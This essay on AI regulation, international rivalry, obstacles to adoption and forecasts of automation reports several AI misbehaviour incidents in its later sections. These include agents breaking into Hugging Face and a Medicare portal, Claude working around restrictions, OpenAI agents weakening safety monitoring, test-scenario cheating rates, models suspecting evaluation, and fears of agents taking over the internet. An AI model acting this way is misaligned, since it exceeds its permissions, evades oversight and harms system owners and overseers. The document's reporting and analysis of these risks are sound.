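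Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. They call arms control imperfect because it has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. But eight decades after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, and the world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Even their comparison allows for a lot of restraint, although that restraint came only after the leading powers had built huge arsenals.

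AI has uses at both ends of this range. A country that falls behind in hacking, weapons or automated AI research may face a stronger enemy within a year or two. A country that requires a doctor to sign off on every scan read by software pays more for health care, which weakens it only slowly. I expect rivalry to wear down restraints on research and military use much faster than rules like the one on scans.

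### When going slowly is the better choice

Leaving rivalry aside, slow adoption can be the best policy for a country when people learn about a technology's risks over time and can't fully reverse the harm, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023).

Suppose adopting AI in an industry is worth 100 if it proves safe, but has a one-in-five chance of causing permanent damage of 300. Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by a tenth. If the year reveals whether AI is safe, society can adopt it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average. If society could instead undo any damage for 20, adopting now would be worth 76, which is better than waiting.

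Companies may adopt AI now even when society would be better off if they waited. A company that pays for only a tenth of the damage expects 80 − 6 = 74 from adopting now, slightly more than the 72 from waiting.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path is to adopt a technology slowly at first and then speed up. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster productivity growth can even make slower adoption better. Doubling every amount in the example doubles the advantage of waiting, from 52 to 104.

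Waiting helps only if people learn something from it. If they learned nothing during the year and society adopted AI anyway, waiting would be worth just 12. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show how dangerous AI might behave. He now thinks an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. A ban on all use could increase the risk if some dangers appear only in practice, which is a reason to prefer small, supervised trials like Utah's.

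How much rivalry weakens the case for waiting depends on where the harm would fall. A country gains much less by waiting alone if a rival's AI could cause a worldwide disaster. But if the harm would stay where people use the AI, as with wrong prescriptions, the country still protects its own patients by waiting, and it can learn from the rival's mistakes.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

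Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that large, visible failures might scare people into regulating AI. One such failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible for one laboratory to slow down alone.

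The letter asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more urgently that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

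Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. He gave two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that more capable agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors.
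- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In the two-state game, inspectors of this kind would detect cheating sooner. The second step needs governments because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be illegal, presumably under competition law.

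In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. One proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. If a laboratory otherwise took six months between such models, the wait would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. On the same assumption, that slows progress by about 7%.

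Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to Amodei's role. Karpf wants regulation, but doesn't want a company that is winning the race to decide how it is run.

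The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because a speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage and the fixed costs of audits are hardest on small companies. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, responded favourably to the September essay, and Anthropic accepted evaluators before any law required them. A rule can make its author richer and still reduce the danger, though the author's financial interest is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits.

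Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards. When applicants choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and he concedes that this works well only if a company is near the front, which itself speeds up the race.

A lot of money is also at stake. According to Axios, companies tied to AI account for about 40% of the American stock market's value. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly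 still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Trump's response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". It carries no penalty, so it does little to change the incentive to race, though the evaluators could make racing easier to detect.

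### What Washington and Beijing might agree

Trump's statements have varied. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two November remarks are compatible if he would accept light rules but fears that strict ones would give China the lead.

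China's leaders have begun to talk about the danger more openly. At a September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders believe this, joint restraint looks better to them than it does in the first version of the game. But a country that is behind also gains when the country ahead slows down, so we can't tell from the change in tone how much China would give up.

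The two governments agreed at the summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Huizhong Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless said in November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

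An incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* makes the most ambitious proposal. It points out a conflict in Amodei's plan, which would restrict China's access to chips and also ask China to limit how much it uses AI to improve AI. With few chips, China's best hope of catching up is better algorithms. If China stopped pursuing them while the chip controls remained, it would fall permanently behind.

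Suppose the chip controls cut China's payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 0.5. China would then prefer that both countries race, which gives it 1, even if inspectors could enforce the agreement perfectly. LawAI therefore proposes that the United States give China equal access to chips in exchange for a mutual limit on AI self-improvement. It cites as precedent the Cold War treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons. It wants to keep the controls until there is a deal, because they give the United States something to offer.

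Washington would have little reason to accept equality if it expected to win the race outright. Enforcement would also be harder than it was for missiles, which inspectors can count, because a laboratory can hide a better algorithm. If China broke the agreement, it would keep any chips it had already received, though delivering them in stages could reduce that risk.

### Which rules are loosening?

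Governments loosened some AI rules in 2026 and tightened others.

| Subject | Direction in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in hiring, credit and similar decisions | Looser | The EU postponed its duties and Colorado replaced its law |
| Sexual images made without consent | Tighter | The EU's new ban |
| Safety reporting by leading developers | Tighter | California's law took effect |
| Release of the most powerful models | Tighter, case by case | US officials held back several models |
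| Chips for Chinese laboratories | Tighter | The US rule on renting chips abroad |
| The speed of AI research | No binding limit | The White House accord is voluntary |

The American restrictions on releases are the most surprising because the administration opposes strict regulation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found it had similar abilities. Officials may be less willing to wait for a new law when they think a model threatens national security.

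A government that fears falling behind a rival has reason to relax rules that slow its own companies and to restrict the chips the rival needs. A research limit that slowed both countries would require them to agree, but by early December they had agreed only to keep talking and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

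## Could more capable AI remove the brakes itself?

Rivalry gives governments and managers a reason to remove obstacles to AI adoption. AI might also remove some of them itself, for example by rewriting the old software it has to connect to or filling in the forms an approval requires. If better models can do most of this work, the slow adoption of the past few years is a poor guide to the next ten years.

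### Work and permission

Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove the main obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long chain of causes between a more capable model and a changed society, in which improving the model speeds up only the beginning. They therefore expect gradual effects even if abilities advance rapidly, and tell readers not to change their minds because of one disappointing model or one breakthrough.

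Besides conceding that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, they expect that any error would be wholesale rather than slight.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on a clearer test with three *AI 2027* authors in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone builds and deploys such systems within ten years. They doubt that a laboratory can build one alone, because they think the system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve.

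The *AI 2027* camp also concedes that AI will spread fairly gradually until it gets close to strong AGI, as industries hand over one task after another. Both camps can therefore explain the 2026 adoption figures, so those figures can't show which is right about what comes later.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for obstacles that need somebody's permission, which AI can't give itself, than for obstacles that need work. Better AI can do more of that work, even when the obstacle is outside the AI system. For example, an AI system can fill in a tax form.

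Even the best-known advocates of the slow view want to remove some obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking how to remove it. For example, if clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such questions.

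### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One such tool did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that buys such a tool needs long meetings, a large budget, IT specialists and training sessions, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

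General AI also fits into existing work more easily than specialised software does. People can consult it in ordinary language, as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without redesigning how they work.

The two camps cite very different figures for how many doctors consult chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions and samples must have differed a lot. Whichever figure is closer, doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to buy one, but the rule that reserves diagnosis for doctors still leaves the decision to them.

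Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how to measure AI use. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one conversation could shape a national policy. It notes that four popular chatbots, when asked how to set tariffs, recommended much the same odd formula that the Trump administration used in 2025. The administration denies that AI chose the rates.

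The AI Futures Project concedes that adopting AI is harder in factories, because companies would have to build robots and refit their plants. It expects advanced AI to help with planning and bureaucracy.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people blame slow adoption for AI's limited economic impact when the real cause is that AI still lacks the necessary abilities. He compares adopting AI with hiring, which companies do all the time even though new employees need months to learn the job and may turn out to be bad at it. A truly human-like AI, he says, could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. He also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants start work without waiting for the economy to reorganise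 around them.

Patel thinks the main thing models lack is the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. But other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and most jobs contain hundreds of such small tasks, so nobody could afford to train a model for each one. In Patel's own business, models choose clips from his interviews passably but don't improve with feedback as an employee would, so he still hires people.

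Tests in 2026 support him. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

But the comparison with hiring leaves out the need for permission. Employers already have contracts, payrolls and insurance designed for people, and courts know whom to hold responsible when a person makes a mistake. Skilled immigrants don't always start work at once either. Even an excellent foreign surgeon usually has to repeat years of training before operating in the United States.

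When Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before large companies do. A programmer can set it up alone and start using it immediately. Both kinds of company get the same product, so a lack of AI ability can't easily explain the delay, although large companies may have older code that is harder for AI to work with. Amodei blames legal review, security and compliance checks, and the time executives need to justify the spending and explain it to the managers below them.

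Amodei sells the product, so he has a reason to blame his customers' procedures. But he also acknowledged limits in the AI itself, telling Patel that it could not yet do everything a skilled person can and still needed to become more reliable at using a computer.

His example suggests a delay of months for a tool that fits into an existing job. That is too long to fit Patel's theory that capable AI would spread almost at once, but much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for structural adaptation. Coding is probably close to the best case for fast adoption, because a programmer needs no licence and can test the result.

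Patel also argues that if models could do what knowledge workers do, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude short of that potential. He has estimated the world's wages at more than $50 trillion, about 500 times the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026, so the shortfall is closer to three orders of magnitude. But low revenue can't settle whether models lack the ability, because slow adoption would also cause it.

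### Work that AI can take over

AI can already help to connect software, train staff and draft documents. These tasks take up only part of the time an organisation needs.

Suppose a large company needs 40 weeks to adopt an AI agent. It spends 20 weeks connecting old software, training staff and writing documents, and another 20 on legal review, security checks and budget decisions. If AI makes the first group of tasks ten times as fast, the company still needs 22 weeks. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the total couldn't fall below 20 weeks unless the reviewers and decision-makers also moved faster. Some do when the gain is large enough. Amodei says many companies have taken shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code.

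Someone also has to tell the AI what to do. Amodei gives the example of an old program that checks code before release and has to be rewritten for AI. The model can rewrite it, but an employee first has to notice the problem and ask.

The way OpenAI sells its agents suggests that they can't yet do all this alone. According to the online notes *Recursive self-improvement*, OpenAI has set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, that places engineers inside client organisations. It would have less reason to send people if its software could handle the work, though customers may also want a person they can hold responsible. A few engineers with good agents might do what once took a large team. Neither Amodei's account nor OpenAI's new business shows how much sooner an organisation finishes changing when agents do much of the work.

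AI could weaken the effect of regulatory fragmentation by making paperwork cheaper. In the earlier example of five markets with different rules, the small firm entered only two because each rulebook cost it 0.8 million a year. If AI cut that to less than 0.1 million, the firm would enter all five without any government changing a rule. This applies to the cost of reading rules and writing reports, but not to the cost of an outside audit or a different product that one country requires.

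Cheaper integration can also ease coordination failures. Each of the ten firms in the supply chain had to pay 6 to convert and gained 1 for every firm that converted, including itself. At that cost, six firms that trusted one another had to convert together to avoid a loss. If AI halved the cost to 3, three would be enough. AI would have to cut the cost by more than five sixths, to below 1, before a firm would convert regardless of what the others did.

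### Firms built around AI

A new firm has no old software to connect and no employees to retrain. If it wins customers from older firms, it can change an industry even when none of them reorganise, so the boldest adopters could set the pace for everyone else.

How quickly that happens depends on how much faster the new firms grow. Suppose firms built around AI start with 5% of an industry's sales.

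| How much faster their sales grow than other firms' sales | Years until they have half the market |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | 31 |
| 40% a year | 9 |
| 100% a year | 4 |

With a modest advantage over existing firms, firms built around AI take a generation to transform an industry, but with a very large one they take less time than many existing firms need to reorganise. Regulation can turn a large advantage into a small one. If a clinic built around AI still needs a doctor to approve each decision, it can't treat many more patients per doctor than an ordinary clinic.

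Anthropic is a firm built around AI, and it grew far faster than anything in the table. Amodei told Patel that its revenue rose about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But Anthropic sells AI, so its growth mostly reflects other firms' demand for its product. It is weak evidence that a bank or a haulage company could gain as much by organising around AI.

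Waymo is a better example outside software, because it sells an old service, taxi rides. It avoided conflicts like those between developers, hospitals and insurers that slow AI in radiology, but it couldn't avoid New York's law. Doctronic also designed its service around AI, and it could begin renewing prescriptions only because Utah agreed to waive its rules. All of these firms succeeded or are still operating, and a fair test would also count the AI-based firms that failed.

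### Obstacles that need somebody's consent

Better AI can remove some liability problems without any change in the law. In the earlier example, a lawyer who gained $200 per case from an AI tool turned it down because one case in 200 contained a $50,000 error, an average loss of $250 per case. If a better model made such an error in one case in 300, the average loss would fall to about $167 and the lawyer would use the tool. A lower error rate does less to reassure insurers, who fear many claims at once from a single faulty program.

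Granting a licence or changing a law requires a decision by an official, a court or a legislature. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That could mean helping an agency read applications faster, which needs only the agency's agreement, or persuading officials and voters to change the rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI will have difficulty persuading lawyers to give up the licensing rules that protect their incomes. It might more easily persuade a legislature whose voters would benefit from cheaper legal advice. But lawyers could use the same AI to argue for keeping the rules.

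Some ways of removing obstacles would also be dangerous. In the joint statement, both camps agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over government decisions. If an AI could override a regulator's objections, that would be a reason for more regulation.

Physical tests need both permission and time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could gather experience. The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive within months, so a better AI might learn from far less experience. But proving that a driver is safe takes longer than learning to drive. Human driving results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do better. That is close to the total distance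 Waymo's driverless cars had covered by mid-2026. Faster learning would not reduce the distance required, unless regulators accepted simulations or counts of less serious crashes instead.

| Obstacle | What better AI can do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting old software | Most of the work | Permission to access the systems |
| Training staff | Explain itself, or need less explaining | Time to change habits |
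| Differing rules | Read the rules and write the reports | Audits, signatures and separate products |
| Firms waiting for each other | Make switching cheaper | Trust, unless switching costs almost nothing |
| Liability | Make fewer errors | Insurers' fear of many claims at once |
| Licences and laws | Help with applications and arguments | A vote or an official decision |
| Safety tests | Choose better tests and simulate some | Evidence that regulators will accept |

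### When agents ignore restrictions

To connect an AI agent to a company's systems, someone has to give it passwords and access. Incidents in 2026 have made that look riskier. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

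Companies want an agent to keep trying when old software gets in the way, but to stop when a security rule does. The two obstacles can look much alike to the agent, so the persistence that makes it good at integration can also make it dangerous to let into a company's systems.

Some new barriers have already followed. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI. If California wins its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, other companies may become more careful about what they let agents do.

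The incidents have not visibly reduced ordinary use. The share of American businesses using AI was still rising in December. That figure includes any use, so a firm that kept its chatbot but cancelled a plan for autonomous agents would still be counted. Consumers can also be forgiving. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, but the AI Futures Project notes that millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

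More reliable agents could lower this barrier. In December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. If an agent saved a firm $50 per run and cheated as often at work as in the tests, the firm would at least break even with GPT-6.2 Astra as long as each case of cheating cost it no more than $6,250. With Grok 4.7 the limit would be about $98.

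But tests may understate the risk if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. An early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96% of cases in a British government alignment test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the joint statement a year earlier, both camps had predicted that AI would remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Until buyers can trust the tests, many will want people to check the agents' work, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

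### When forecasters expect full automation

Forecasts of when AI could do all human work range from next year to the next century, partly because they describe different events.

| Who, and when they answered | What they were dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Three *AI 2027* authors, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
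| Experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The dates from 2023 come from the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The 69-year gap between its two medians is better evidence that researchers expect some delay than of how long it will be, because the later date is very unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that in the 2022 survey, the median for full automation was 2164. The 2023 median was 48 years sooner, while the date for machines outperforming humans moved 13 years sooner. Nothing that happened in the economy that year could justify such a large change in the date for full automation.

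The dates from spring 2026 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile and told respondents to assume this would happen before 2100, which leaves out the possibility that it takes longer. The question was about ability, so slow adoption doesn't explain the late dates. The word "every" may explain them, because it makes the date depend on the hardest occupation.

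People who follow AI closely have changed their forecasts a lot. In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected human-like AI within a decade or two. By November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026), though he still thought that models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness at work.

That month, Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, and *AI 2027* author Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that even the lower figure was high enough to need a plan.

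### What forecasters have got wrong so far

Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have recently been too low. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he still expected models to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

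The joint statement also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That was too cautious, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, more than two years before that date, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

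Forecasts of AI's wider effects have more often been too high. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technological predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like eerily accurate. But they say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. Patel says he made a similar mistake. In 2023 Amodei told him that within three years AI would be hard to distinguish from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Amodei was right, but Patel had assumed such a system could also automate much of white-collar work.

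| Forecast | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Ability | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Revenue | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Use | True at Anthropic and some customers, by his account |
| 32% of McKinsey's respondents, 2025: AI shrinks their workforce within a year | Wider effects | 14% reported this in 2026 |
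| Hinton, 2016: hospitals can stop training radiologists | Wider effects | American hospitals train and employ more of them |

Amodei's forecast about code shows how easily people can mistake the use of AI for an effect on productivity. Anthropic put Claude's share of its new code at more than 80% in May 2026, which may or may not reach the 90% he forecast. Amodei calls the share of code a very weak measure. He told Patel in February that coding models made Anthropic only about 15 to 20% faster overall, although by his account they already wrote nearly all of its code.

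Revenue is a better measure of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers have to pay. Patel predicted in December 2025 that by 2030 models would bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue keeps tripling each year, it will pass $200 billion in early 2027. His revenue forecast would then come true about three years early, though he could still be right about knowledge work.

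Based on this record, forecast dates for what AI will be able to do should probably be earlier, and those for when it will change employment should probably be later. The evidence for moving the employment dates is weaker. Todd could check benchmark scores and revenue against published numbers, but few people make forecasts about wider effects that are precise enough to score. The failed forecasts in the table are also well known, while correct forecasts of small effects attract less attention.

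The record also cannot show what would happen after AI automated its own research, because no forecast about that can be checked yet. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 should be easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Robots that good would remove one of the technical obstacles that the AI Futures Project concedes exist in factories, but companies would still have to build them in large numbers.
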